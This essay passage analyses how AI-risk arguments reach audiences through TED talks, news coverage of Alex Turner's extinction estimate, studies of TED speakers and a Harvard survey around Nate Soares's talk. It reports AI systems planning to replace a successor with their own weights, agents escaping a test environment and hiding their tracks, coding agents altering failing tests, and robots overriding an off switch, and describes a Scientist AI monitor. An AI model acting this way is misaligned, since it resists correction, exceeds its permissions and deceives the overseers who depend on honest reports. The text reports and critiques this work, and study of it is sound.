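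Suppose she chooses wrongly with probability e, whatever the stakes. If the action is good, she lets it go ahead with probability 1 − e, which contributes 6 − 6e. If it is bad, she lets it go ahead with probability e, which contributes −8e. Waiting is therefore worth 6 − 14e, which is negative once e exceeds 6/14, or about 43 percent. The robot then does better for her by switching itself off.

A robot that switches itself off is useless but harmless. The danger comes when the robot expects the action to do more good than harm. If the bad outcome costs 10 instead of 20, acting at once is worth +2 and waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot will ignore a human who errs more than 40 percent of the time. This limit falls as the robot becomes more confident. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot waits only if the human's error rate is lower than its estimate of the chance that the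 action is bad, so a robot that is 99 percent sure the action is good will bypass anyone who errs more than once in a hundred decisions.

A fixed error rate simplifies the arithmetic, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. In their model, the probability that the human allows an action of value U is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), and a larger β means a more erratic person. With β = 10 and the original stakes, the human would wrongly stop the good action 27 percent of the time and allow the very bad one 12 percent of the time. Waiting would then be worth about 3.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any pattern of beliefs and errors, on the grounds that the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic.

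Russell's prepared talk does not state the condition that the human must usually be right. The robot in the talk says the human will switch it off *only* if it is doing something wrong, which assumes that condition, and Russell presented this as sound reasoning. He did discuss human failings, including the Go champion Lee Sedol's losing move, but as an obstacle to working out what people want.

The condition came up in the last minute on stage, when Chris Anderson asked whether designers could program a robot to comply whenever anyone tries to switch it off. "Absolutely not," Russell said, and asked whether parents would want a five-year-old to be able to switch off a self-driving car on the way to preschool. The paper makes the same point with a toddler. Russell added that the more rational the person is, the more willing the robot should be to let them switch it off. Viewers who watched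 to the end heard the condition, though Russell didn't connect it with the theorem.

Russell also changed what the theorem was about. It concerns the robot's incentive to wait, but he told the audience that people would be better off with the robot than without it. In this game, the weaker claim that people would be no worse off holds even if the human makes mistakes, because a robot that expects bad results from both acting and waiting can switch itself off. But that claim requires the robot's probabilities to be right. With the original stakes, the robot might believe that the action is good with probability 0.99 when the true probability is 0.6. If the human errs 5 percent of the time, the robot calculates that acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting about 9.4, so it acts. At the true probability, the human loses 2 on average, whereas waiting would have gained her 5.3.

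Anderson came close to this problem when he asked what would stop a superintelligence from deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance. Russell replied that the machine would become more certain only as it became more correct. If that is true, the overconfident robot in the example can't exist. But designers would have to make the machine work this way, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

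The paper also assumes that the robot makes a single decision and can learn what the human wants only from her choice. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows, and finds that a robot may then avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational.

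Nobody could explain all of this in 18 minutes. Russell told the audience that the off switch was a very simple example and only a first step. He didn't expect a quick solution to the larger problem of predicting what people would prefer, and he thought the hardest part was weighing many people's preferences against each other. But he didn't explain what the off-switch result depended on.

### Bengio's experiments and his proposal

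In *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, Bengio (2025) relied on experiments instead of a theorem. He said that recent studies had found tendencies towards deception, cheating and self-preservation in the most advanced AI systems, and he described one experiment in which an AI read in its input that a new version would replace it. In its chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem, the AI planned to replace the new version with its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned).

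Bengio's description includes one test condition, that the AI learned from its input that it would be replaced. To judge the result, a viewer would also need to know what goal the researchers set and whether they told the AI to pursue it at any cost. If they did, the experiment would be a version of Russell's coffee problem, and the AI's plan would be less surprising. The viewer would also need to know how often the AI made such a plan, because the same anecdote could describe an AI that does so in 2 runs out of 100 or one that does so in 90. Even 2 percent would be a serious problem in a product that people use millions of times a day.

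The claim about these experiments became stronger each time someone retold it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio wrote with colleagues and published two months before the talk, says they demonstrate that deception and self-preservation are possible. On stage, he called these behaviors tendencies. TED's blurb for the video claims that AI models have "already learned to deceive, cheat, self-preserve and slip out of our control".

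In 2025 the blurb went beyond the study that Bengio described, because an AI that plans an escape during a test has not slipped out of anyone's control. The blurb is closer to the truth now. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). Investigators found that many of the agents had tried to cover their tracks. The incident supports what the blurb says about deception and control better than what it says about self-preservation.

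Bengio also didn't define his measure when he said that the duration of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. That rate matches the long-run figure from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) measures duration as the time a skilled person would need, and counts tasks at which the AI succeeds only half the time. An employer would want a higher success rate. The omission made AI sound more reliable than it was, but Bengio didn't exaggerate the speed of progress, since METR now puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

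He even shortened the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, which he had signed. He told the audience that it made reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but left out the rest of the sentence, which places that risk alongside others such as pandemics and nuclear war. Without the comparison, listeners can't tell how high a priority the signatories had in mind.

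Bengio's remedy is more radical than Russell's. Russell would still build machines that act, but make them uncertain about what people want. Bengio wants to build a powerful AI, which he calls Scientist AI, that has no goals of its own and takes no actions. One part of it would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty, so that the system doesn't give a confident answer when several theories fit the data. It is meant to explain the world, whereas today's systems learn to imitate or please people.

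In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio proposed using a Scientist AI both to advance human knowledge and to monitor AI agents that might misbehave. Suppose an agent that manages a company's computers tries to delete some old files. If the Scientist AI estimates a 3 percent chance of serious harm and the company's limit is 1 percent, a simple program blocks the deletion. The monitor needs no goals of its own, because it only has to predict what the deletion would do.

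People need the monitor most when an action is unfamiliar, but it has the least data to learn from in those cases. The company would also have to apply its limit to whole plans, because an agent that takes 100 steps, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance of disaster, stays under a 1 percent limit at each step but has a 39 percent chance of causing a disaster overall. A careless user could also turn the Scientist AI into something like an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer.

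The paper's full title includes the question of whether Scientist AI can offer a safer path. The talk's title refers to "a Safer Path" without a question mark, and TED's blurb calls the proposal "a bold plan to keep AI safe". At an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, Bengio said that building non-agentic AI first was "maybe" a path towards safe agents. TED's blurb could have included that one-word caveat. Bengio did keep some caveats in the TED talk, saying that current systems were still weak at planning and that nobody yet knew how to make sure future ones wouldn't turn against people.

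### Turner's one in three

Turner, an AI safety researcher who left Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026, spoke at the World Summit held by NDTV, an Indian broadcaster whose websites also covered the sessions. NDTV Profit's *NDTV World Summit 2026* (2026) lists his session for 23 October as "Sounding the Alarm: Will AI Wipe Out Humanity?", with the next session starting half an hour later. The organisers had made extinction the subject before he spoke.

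NDTV Profit (2026), NDTV's business site, reported that Turner saw roughly a one-in-three chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction "or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation". It added that he called this an intuitive assessment based on his experience, not the output of a formal model. NDTV's main news site ran the story under the headline *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*, which left out the possibility of derailment and the caveat, and added a ten-year deadline.

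Other outlets repeated the figure. RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) is close to the version on NDTV's news site. Origo's Hungarian article *Tíz éven belül kipusztulhat az emberiség* (2026), which credits the Daily Mail, gives the same deadline but identifies the number as Turner's personal estimate. NDTV also published a Hindi article, *चैटबॉट नहीं, ये AI हैं इंसानों के लिए खतरा* (2026).

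| Report | What has a one-in-three chance | Deadline | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | Extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation | None | Intuitive assessment |
| NDTV in Hindi (text) | Extinction or the complete ruin of civilisation | None | Estimate from experience |
| NDTV in English | AI kills humanity | 10 years | Not given |
| RadarOnline | AI kills humanity | 10 years | Not given |
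| Origo | AI destroys humanity | 10 years | Personal estimate |

The reports that give a deadline mention only the narrower outcome. Turner may have mentioned both outcomes at different points in the session, or a reporter may have merged two remarks. NDTV's English headline puts the claim in quotation marks, but all five articles give the figure in the reporter's words. Only a recording of the session could settle what he said.

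A one-in-three chance of extinction *or* derailment sets only an upper limit on the chance of extinction, which could be, for example, 30 percent or 3 percent. Turner put the chance of extinction from AGI at 10 percent or more in *Notes from a talk originally given at my alma mater*, his notes for a panel at a college reunion in 2025. This is consistent with the later one-in-three figure, so the two numbers don't show that his fear tripled in a year.

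According to NDTV, Turner also said, "It depends on what we do next." A single estimate can hide that dependence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he thinks the risk is 50 percent if companies carry on as they are and 10 percent if governments slow them down, and that both courses are equally likely. His overall estimate would be 30 percent, close to the one he gave. A listener who heard only that figure could take it as a reason to give up, without learning that government action would cut the risk from 50 percent to 10 percent. NDTV Profit reported that Turner thought trustworthy AI was a solvable scientific problem and wanted governments to license the largest training runs and slow them down.

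The Hindi headline makes a different error, presenting the 33 percent probability of an event as the share of the population that could be wiped out. A disaster that killed a third of humanity would be the worst in history, but it would leave more than five billion people alive and might not count as an existential risk. The article under the headline states the probability correctly and includes Turner's caveat.

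At the same summit, Turner said that superintelligence could be only a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. In an interview on the sidelines, he told NDTV that he expected AGI in two to three years. These timelines seem to conflict, because on the usual definitions superintelligence can't arrive before AGI. Turner may have given an early possibility first and his actual expectation in the interview. He may also have been using a looser definition of superintelligence, since he said that AI was already "in many ways superintelligent" at mathematics. He explained that AI's abilities are "spiky", meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others, but the headline omitted that qualification.

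TED talks are less exposed to this kind of distortion because anyone can check a headline against the published video, though most people who see the headline won't.

### What a short talk can keep

Lay listeners can form an opinion about AI without knowing the off-switch theorem. Russell's line about the coffee is faithful to the paper and easy to remember, and it will help a voter more than an error rate of 43 percent. Even a garbled number can lead people to a sensible decision. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) invites readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Passengers who would refuse to fly at odds of one in a thousand would also refuse at 10 percent or 33 percent.

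The comparison with Boeing is misleading in one respect. An aircraft maker can base its estimate on crash records and tests of parts, while Turner based his on judgment. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has said that the prediction of AI destroying humanity is "not grounded on science", according to Khaleej Times' *Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm* (2026). Huang is not neutral, because Nvidia earns its money from the AI boom. But people who hear him may feel deceived if they mistook the one-in-three figure for a measurement, and may stop listening to reasonable warnings. They would have less reason to do so if they had known it was an estimate.

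A speaker can admit uncertainty or state a condition in a few seconds. Turner's notes for the college reunion describe his 10 percent as "subjective and not rigorously derived", which takes about two seconds to say. Russell could have added, in about six seconds, that his robot lets you switch it off as long as it has more reason to doubt itself than to doubt you. His talk had room for that sentence, since it spent more than a minute and a half on joking imaginary conversations with Siri and a household robot, though the jokes did show how hard it is to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

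Definitions take longer, because an unfamiliar word often needs an example, but they still fit in a short talk if the speaker uses only a few technical terms. Turner's notes, meant for educated people outside the field, define a superintelligence as far smarter than the smartest person ever, where "smart" means able to complete difficult and novel tasks. They then list five premises that lead to his conclusion, so a listener who doubts that such a system's goals would conflict with people's can see which premise to reject.

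Disagreement among experts is the hardest thing to include in a talk. A speaker can mention it in one sentence, but a fair account has to give the other side's reasons, and someone with 18 minutes has little incentive to spend three on that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in their paper that some people see no reason for an AI to resist shutdown unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. Russell left these sceptics out of his talk but named Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Alan Turing as people who had worried about AI. When NDTV asked Turner about the split in the industry, he mentioned the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had once compared fear of killer AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Turner said that being famous doesn't mean someone understands this subject. By that standard, audiences also shouldn't trust Bengio just because he is the most cited computer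 scientist in the world, as he told them.

An interviewer can make up for some of this loss. In less than a minute, Anderson got Russell to explain why a robot shouldn't always obey its off switch. Speakers without an interviewer can put the caveat in the same sentence as the number, so that a reporter has to cut it deliberately. The headline can still misstate the claim. NDTV's Hindi reporter kept the odds, the wider outcome and the caveat, but the headline changed a one-in-three chance to a third of the population.

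## Who gets the stage and what audiences reward

Turner's remark that fame doesn't make someone an expert on AI echoes an old complaint about TED. Researchers have collected data on who speaks there and how viewers respond, but mostly for talks from before 2014 and across all of TED's subjects. The one study of AI talks covers only five.

### Whom TED chooses

Sugimoto and colleagues identified 998 speakers in the 1,202 talks for which they had collected view counts, counting each person once and excluding groups, fictional characters and animals. Of these speakers, 27 percent were women and 21 percent were academics, defined as people with a doctorate and a post at an academic institution.

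The other 79 percent may still have known their subjects. TED invites musicians to play and designers to talk about design, and much of the expertise in AI is in companies. By this definition, Bostrom, Russell and Choi were academics when they spoke, but Booch wasn't. Neither is Demis Hassabis, who has a doctorate and a share of a Nobel Prize in chemistry but runs Google's AI laboratory. Sam Harris, who wasn't an AI specialist, is in the same group as Hassabis because he has no academic post either.

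Most of the academics TED chose were eminent. Of the 183 whose rank Sugimoto and colleagues found, 134 were full professors and only five were assistant professors, the most junior professorial rank in America. About three quarters worked at one of the world's top 200 universities. Seventy-seven percent had more citations than average for the journals they published in, and the group's papers taken together had more than three times the world average. These figures show that the speakers were good at research, but not that they spoke about their own specialism, since nobody compared the subject of each talk with the speaker's publications.

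Using the same data, Sugimoto and colleagues found that a talk made no apparent difference to later citations. For academics whose first talk came out in 2007, 2008 or 2009, they calculated the share of each person's total citations, excluding self-citations, that came in each year around the talk. Among the 32 academics in the 2009 group, the median share was 7 percent in the year before the talk, 8.5 percent in the year after it, and 7.4 percent the year after that.

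The median share hardly changed in the 2008 group. In the 2007 group, it rose from 7 percent in the year before the talk to 14.2 percent in the fourth year after it, but this group had only 18 members and their citations were already rising before they spoke.

This comparison is too weak to rule out a benefit. It has no control group of similar professors who never spoke at TED. Many of the speakers were late in their careers, and if citations to their work would otherwise have fallen, a flat rate would hide a gain. Papers prompted by a talk also take a year or more to appear, and the researchers could follow the 2009 group for only two years.

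### What viewers respond to

Academics do at least as well with viewers as other speakers. On YouTube, the median talk by an academic had 268 comments, and about 95 percent of its votes were likes. For other speakers, the figures were 189 comments and 93 percent. Academics also drew more comments on TED's own site.

Their talks had somewhat more views too, but the gap could be chance. If academics and others were equally popular, a gap as large as the one on YouTube would turn up about 1.2 percent of the time. Sugimoto and colleagues had set the limit for a significant result at 1 percent, because testing five measures at once made it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance.

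The speaker's sex made a clearer difference, but only on YouTube, where the median talk by a man had about 53,000 views and the median talk by a woman had about 39,000. Talks by men also got a higher share of likes there. On TED's site, the gap in views was small enough to be due to chance.

Neither an academic's citation record nor the rank of their university predicted how many people watched their talk. Viewers may not know or care about either. But most of these academics were already distinguished, so there was little variation to analyze.

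Tsou, Thelwall and colleagues (2014), in *A Community of Curious Souls*, read the comments that the earlier study had only counted. They began with 595 comments on 300 science and technology talks, half from TED's site and half from YouTube. Coders who didn't know which site a comment came from judged that 73 percent of the comments on TED's site and 57 percent of those on YouTube were about the content of the talk. Nearly 6 percent of the YouTube comments insulted other commenters, compared with less than 1 percent on TED's site.

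The coding rules may overstate how thoughtful the commenters were. "Great talk" counted as a comment on content, as did any comment that discussed both the content and the speaker. TED's lead over YouTube came mainly from people who repeated points from the talk. People who argued with the speaker's points were equally uncommon on both sites, at 8 or 9 percent.

For a second sample, Tsou and colleagues chose 196 speakers on all subjects, with equal numbers of men and women and of academics and others, and collected the 15 oldest comments on each talk from each site. Commenters discussed the speaker in 15 percent of comments on women's talks and 10 percent of those on men's, and women received both more praise and more criticism. Commenters discussed the content equally often for both. If the same pattern holds for talks on AI, Choi would have received more comments about herself than Russell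 did, but nobody has counted.

Academics attracted fewer remarks about themselves than other speakers, and fewer positive comments on their talks (33 percent against 37 percent). This seems to conflict with their higher share of likes. Viewers who click "like" may differ from those who comment, since clicking a button takes less commitment than writing a comment, and the oldest comments come from people who watched a talk soon after it appeared. The non-academics also included musicians and celebrities, who bring fans with them.

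### Clarity

A speaker's clarity seems to matter more to viewers than whether the talk is scientific. In *Computational Analysis of Speech Clarity Predicts Audience Engagement in TED Talks*, Segal, Lary and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to rate the clarity of the transcripts of 1,239 talks that appeared between 2006 and 2013. The model rated each transcript 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores. They then checked whether clearer talks had more YouTube views and likes, after controlling for length, topic, scientific content and how many people were searching for TED when the talk came out.

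Clearer talks had more views and likes. A difference of one standard deviation in clarity, or about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale, went with about 57 percent more views and 71 percent more likes. These percentages are converted from differences of 0.31 standard deviations in views and 0.34 in likes, which the researchers measured on a logarithmic scale because a few talks have far more than the rest. Whether the talk was scientific made no detectable difference once clarity was accounted for.

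Everything the researchers measured, including clarity, accounted for 22.5 percent of the variation in views, so they did not measure most of what makes a talk popular. The clarity score alone accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in the early talks, but only about 2 percent in those from 2017 and 2019. Segal and colleagues attribute this drop to TED's talks becoming more alike. The average clarity score had risen since 2007 and the spread had shrunk by over 40 percent, leaving viewers less difference to react to. Most TED Talks on AI are from this later period or after it, so the 2 percent figure is the better guide to them.

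It is also unclear what the score measures. In a test on talks from 2010, the researchers told the model that it was an expert on university teaching rather than on TED lectures, and the correlation between clarity and views fell from 0.39 to 0.20. Segal and colleagues conclude that clarity means different things in different settings. But the TED instruction may instead have led the model to give higher scores to talks that sounded like TED talks. GPT-4o may also have recognised famous talks from its training data and rated them higher, which would produce a correlation with views even if clarity had no effect on them.

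The model was given only the words, so gestures, slides and tone of voice didn't affect the score. The scoring also didn't require checking whether the words were true, so a clear but doubtful claim, such as Harris's 20,000 years of work in a week, would not lower it.

### Five specialists on AI

Righetto (2025), in *A Linguagem sobre Inteligência Artificial no TED Talks*, a master's dissertation from the State University of Londrina in Brazil, studied how specialists talk about AI at TED. She started with 99 technology videos on TED's YouTube channel, kept those from 2022 to 2024, and removed talks that were mainly about robots or were too technical for a general audience. This left 18, and after she had restricted the list to speakers with doctorates she had five:

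- Andrew Ng, a founder of several AI and online education companies, on how small businesses could build their own AI systems.
- Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher, on the energy AI uses, the artists whose work developers take without consent, and biased software.
- Yejin Choi, on the errors of GPT-4 and the need for common sense.
- Fei-Fei Li, who created the image collection ImageNet, on teaching machines to understand and act in three-dimensional space.
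- Hassabis, on AI as a tool for scientific discovery. He was being interviewed, although Righetto's rules excluded interviews.

Righetto interpreted the talks using the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the ability to make people accept one view of the world as simply the way things are. This power depends on the standing people grant the speaker, for example because of a title or reputation, and it works best when nobody notices that power is involved.

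She examined each transcript for how the speaker defined AI, the images and comparisons they used, and the interests she thought lay behind their words. She then judged whether the talk supported or challenged the dominant view, which she took to be that AI is a powerful force for progress. Ng, Li and Hassabis mostly supported it, and Luccioni and Choi mostly challenged it. None fitted one side completely. Ng criticised the concentration of AI in a few big companies, and Choi called AI a powerful tool.

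Ng's talk shows what she was looking for. He told the audience that society would be richer if everyone could build AI systems, much as it became richer when most people learned to read. Righetto points out that Ng's own companies offer courses in AI and a platform for building it, so the future he described would also bring him customers. Viewers would be better able to judge his argument if they knew this, though it doesn't refute what he said.

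Righetto concluded that the talks alternate between technological optimism and warnings about inequality and other social harm, with optimism more prominent. In her view, even the critics accept that AI is immensely powerful and promising, and the experts' standing gives the technology legitimacy, so it seems natural and inevitable.

Her description of the five talks is persuasive, but her claim about legitimacy goes beyond her evidence because it concerns the talks' effect on viewers, whom she didn't study. She suggests that other researchers do so. Optimism leads by only three talks to two, so choosing one different talk could have reversed the result. Another reader might also have classified Li or Choi differently, and the dissertation doesn't include a second reader's judgments for comparison.

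The selection also left out the most frightening talk of the period, Yudkowsky's in 2023, because he has no doctorate, and Bengio didn't speak until 2025. The dissertation therefore covers warnings about present harm but hardly covers the fear of extinction, apart from Choi's use of Bostrom's paper clip example. Luccioni's title, *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think*, shows that she was arguing with people like Yudkowsky and Bengio.

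### The case against the format

Benjamin Bratton, a design theorist at the University of California, San Diego, attacked TED at a TEDx event there in December 2013. He said an astrophysicist friend had presented his work to a possible donor. The donor turned the friend down because the presentation hadn't inspired him, and advised him to be more like the journalist Malcolm Gladwell. Bratton thought it was absurd to ask someone who produces knowledge to imitate someone who repackages it. He argued that TED gives people a feeling of insight about problems that require long, difficult work on history, economics and politics.

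The technology critic Evgeny Morozov had already complained in *The Naked and the TED*, a 2012 essay in The New Republic, that ideas of any quality could become famous through TED. He also accused TED's authors of looking for technical answers to political problems. That charge fits the talks by Russell and Bengio, who proposed new designs for machines, better than the talk by Yudkowsky, who proposed a political remedy, an international ban.

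In *What Was the TED Talk?*, a 2022 essay in The Drift, Oscar Schwartz looked back on years of talks about wonderful futures that mostly hadn't arrived. He also discussed Bill Gates's 2015 TED talk, in which Gates said the world was not ready for the next epidemic. Gates was famous, easy to understand and correct, but governments still weren't ready in 2020. This is more discouraging than a failed prediction for anyone who wants to use TED to warn about AI.

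Chris Anderson replied to Bratton in the Guardian, which had published the text of Bratton's talk, and denied that TED was a recipe for disaster. He defended the 18-minute limit by arguing that cutting a talk makes speakers work out what they want to say, which also responds to the charge of shallowness. This is a good but incomplete reply, because Russell's talk went through that process and still left out the condition on which his theorem depends.

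The reaction of Bratton's donor is harder for TED to answer, because the donor wanted to feel inspired and Anderson's argument is about being concise. A researcher who honestly concludes "we don't know, and it may go badly" can say so concisely and still disappoint him. TED does sometimes put such a person on stage, as it did with Yudkowsky.

The essayist Nassim Taleb called TED "a monstrosity that turns scientists and thinkers into low-level entertainers". Tsou and colleagues quote him and suggest that their results cast doubt on his view, because most commenters on both sites discussed the talks' ideas. That's some evidence that viewers want more than entertainment, but it doesn't show that the ideas reached them intact, because people can also discuss a claim that the speaker has oversimplified.

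### TED AI and its business partners

Some conferences devoted entirely to AI also carry TED's name. In 2025, TEDAI Vienna ran for three days in September and TEDAI San Francisco ran for two days in October. The San Francisco programme mixed TED Talks with panels and interviews, which are much less common at the main TED conference.

The accounting and consulting firm PwC took part in both events and in the main conference in Vancouver. In San Francisco it addressed how AI agents work, how people can build skills for an age of autonomous machines, how companies can move AI from trials into everyday use, and how to govern AI globally. In Vienna it addressed how to "unlock potential" with AI agents and how to lead as AI advances. Before TED2026, PwC invited the public to send in questions, and the first of its three examples was "How can you win with AI?"

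Most of these questions are about how the listener's company can adopt AI well, with adoption itself taken for granted. PwC does say that leaders need strong governance to manage risk, but it treats risk as something for a company to handle while adopting AI. The panel on global governance came closest to the dangers that Bostrom and Bengio described. PwC's business could explain this emphasis without anyone having suppressed the subject. PwC advises companies on using AI, the five specialists it presents all work for its American firm, and its page about the events directs readers to its services for scaling AI.

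PwC writes that it and TED are "coming together" and doesn't mention paying TED. A partner's panel wouldn't necessarily break TED's rule against selling places on its stage, because a panel isn't a TED Talk. But a firm with something to sell still appears under the same name as the talks, and viewers who already confuse TEDx with TED are unlikely to distinguish a partner's panel from a TED Talk.

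People had to apply to attend the Vienna event, which PwC describes as a gathering of business leaders, inventors and thinkers from across industry. Many of them probably came at their employers' expense. Such an audience has more practical reasons to want advice on using AI than a talk on whether anyone should be building it. It is also influential, because its members decide what their companies buy.

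### Fame and expertise

The studies can't show whether TED turns away people who know more in favour of people who are better known, because they include only the people TED accepted. Testing this would require a list of everyone TED considered, a measure of how famous each person was beforehand, and specialists to judge what they knew. Sugimoto and colleagues found Wikipedia pages for 71 percent of the academic speakers, but they looked after the talks, so some speakers may have a page because of TED.

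Righetto's selection weakly supports the charge. Her list shrank from 18 AI talks to five when she restricted it to speakers with doctorates, allowed only one video per speaker and avoided talks on the same theme. If the speakers in the other 13 talks all lacked doctorates, most of the widely watched AI talks in those years came from people without the usual research training. But some of those talks may have been excluded under the other two criteria. A doctorate is also a poor test of expertise in this field, since Brockman helped to build GPT-4 without one.

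The figures support a narrower complaint. TED picks academics who are both expert and prominent, and junior researchers rarely get on stage. This could matter more for alignment than for older subjects, because in a young field a junior researcher may be one of the few people who have worked on a particular problem. Viewers watch academics at least as much as other speakers, so they don't seem to demand celebrities. Testing whether they believe famous speakers more readily would require experiments that change the speaker and keep the message the same.

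Among the AI talks, Harris's is the best example for the critics, because he was well known and wasn't a specialist. But Booch and Russell had the credentials Harris lacked, and they also made mistakes, which a well-informed opponent on the same stage might have caught.

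## Surveys of audiences before and after a warning

Nate Soares warned about AI at a Harvard event in March 2026, where someone questioned him on stage and the organisers surveyed the audience before and after. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Nobody appears to have published a similar survey for a TED Talk on AI, so the Harvard event is one of the closest substitutes. The other main evidence comes from studies that paid people to watch or read warnings in the news media.

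### An evening at Harvard

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, well within TED's limit. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

The MIT student newspaper The Tech covered the argument in *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026). Soares asked people to imagine mad scientists breeding highly intelligent "razor crabs" to run factories and weapons, and said people should worry before the crabs began winning medals in mathematics. He argued that developers grow AI systems through training without knowing what goes on inside them, and that training rewards a stand-in for what people want. Similarly, evolution gave humans a sex drive, which they can now satisfy without having children.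 Soares said that a coding agent told to fix a program will sometimes change the tests the program is failing. If the user objects, it apologises, and sometimes does it again and hides it better. He wanted to stop the development of superintelligence but keep chatbots, self-driving cars and AI for medical research.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, analysed the answers of 89 people who took a survey both before and after an event attended by about 180. Respondents answered the same questions each time, on their own devices. The main question asked for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven bands, such as 40–60 percent.

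The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. The mean rose by much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, with each answer counted as the midpoint of its band. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher band, six moved to a lower one, and 54 (61 percent) chose the same band again.

A median can jump a whole band because it depends only on the middle estimate. Suppose nine people give estimates of 30, 30, 30, 50, 50, 70, 70, 70 and 70 percent. The median is the fifth estimate, 50. If one of the two people at 50 moves to 70 and nobody else changes their estimate, the median rises by 20 points and the mean by about two.

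Kestin and Soares describe the Harvard median as rising from 50 to 70 percent, using the midpoints of the two bands. That is a fair description of the median, but the typical person in the hall gave the same answer both times, and a reader could easily think that person had become 20 points more worried. The bands could also hide or exaggerate changes. Someone who went from 42 to 58 percent would have stayed in the same band, while someone who went from 59 to 61 would have counted as moving 20 points.

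### Who changed their answers

After the event, the survey also asked people how much they had heard or read about the subject before that day.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Same band | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
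| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The total includes one person who had heard nothing and also moved up. Among people who had heard a little, those who moved went up by about 20 points each.

The result for experts depends on two people. If experts were equally likely to move up or down, two who moved would both move down a quarter of the time, so this is very weak evidence that the event made experts less worried. Expertise was also self-reported. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found some of the counterarguments more convincing, such as the idea that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing.

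The rest of the pattern is stronger, but the timing of the familiarity question weakens it. Someone whom Soares had just alarmed might well feel they had known very little beforehand, and someone he had bored might say they had heard it all before. Either reaction would help produce the pattern in the table, even if actual familiarity made no difference.

If the table is right, newcomers and people who knew the subject well gave similar estimates before the event, but newcomers gave higher ones afterward. This is slightly odd, because if the evening had only taught newcomers what the others already knew, the two groups' estimates should have stayed close. Newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. They may have absorbed the case for the danger without knowing the usual replies to it, or the better-read people may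 have become too settled in their views to respond to a good argument.

Kestin and Soares found that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and they see this as a sign that these people had genuinely changed their minds. But an hour with a persuasive speaker could make people more confident whether or not he was right.

### What the Harvard survey can't separate

The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Kestin and Soares calculate that the result is 3,734 times more likely under the best-fitting hypothesis than if the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down. But the ratio doesn't show whether Soares persuaded the audience or they were being polite to him, because either would produce many more rises than falls.

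Some people may have changed their answers out of politeness, since they had just spent an hour hearing about the end of humanity and were asked the same question again in the same room, as part of the event. Anonymity weakens this demand effect, as Kestin and Soares point out, but can't remove it. The differences between groups are some evidence against it, since a wish to please the speaker should have affected the well-read people too. But newcomers may be easier to sway because they had less of an opinion to defend.

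Soares, the speaker, wrote the study with the moderator. They reported unfavorable results as well as favorable ones, and list most of the study's weaknesses themselves. Still, Soares was helping to assess his own performance, and neither man was a neutral judge of which counterarguments the audience should hear.

The organisers had no comparison group. If they had surveyed a similar audience before and after a talk on an unrelated subject, such as black holes, they would know how much people's answers change when they think about the same question twice in one evening.

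The audience was also far from typical. The organisers of the *Harvard Science Book Talk* advertised an "urgent book" about how a machine could wipe out the human species, and publicised the event mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and a bookshop's mailing list. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of the 89 people agreed with the CAIS statement, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Kestin and Soares compare this with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey and 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Afterwards, 96 percent agreed. With agreement already so high, this question could measure little persuasion, although the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent.

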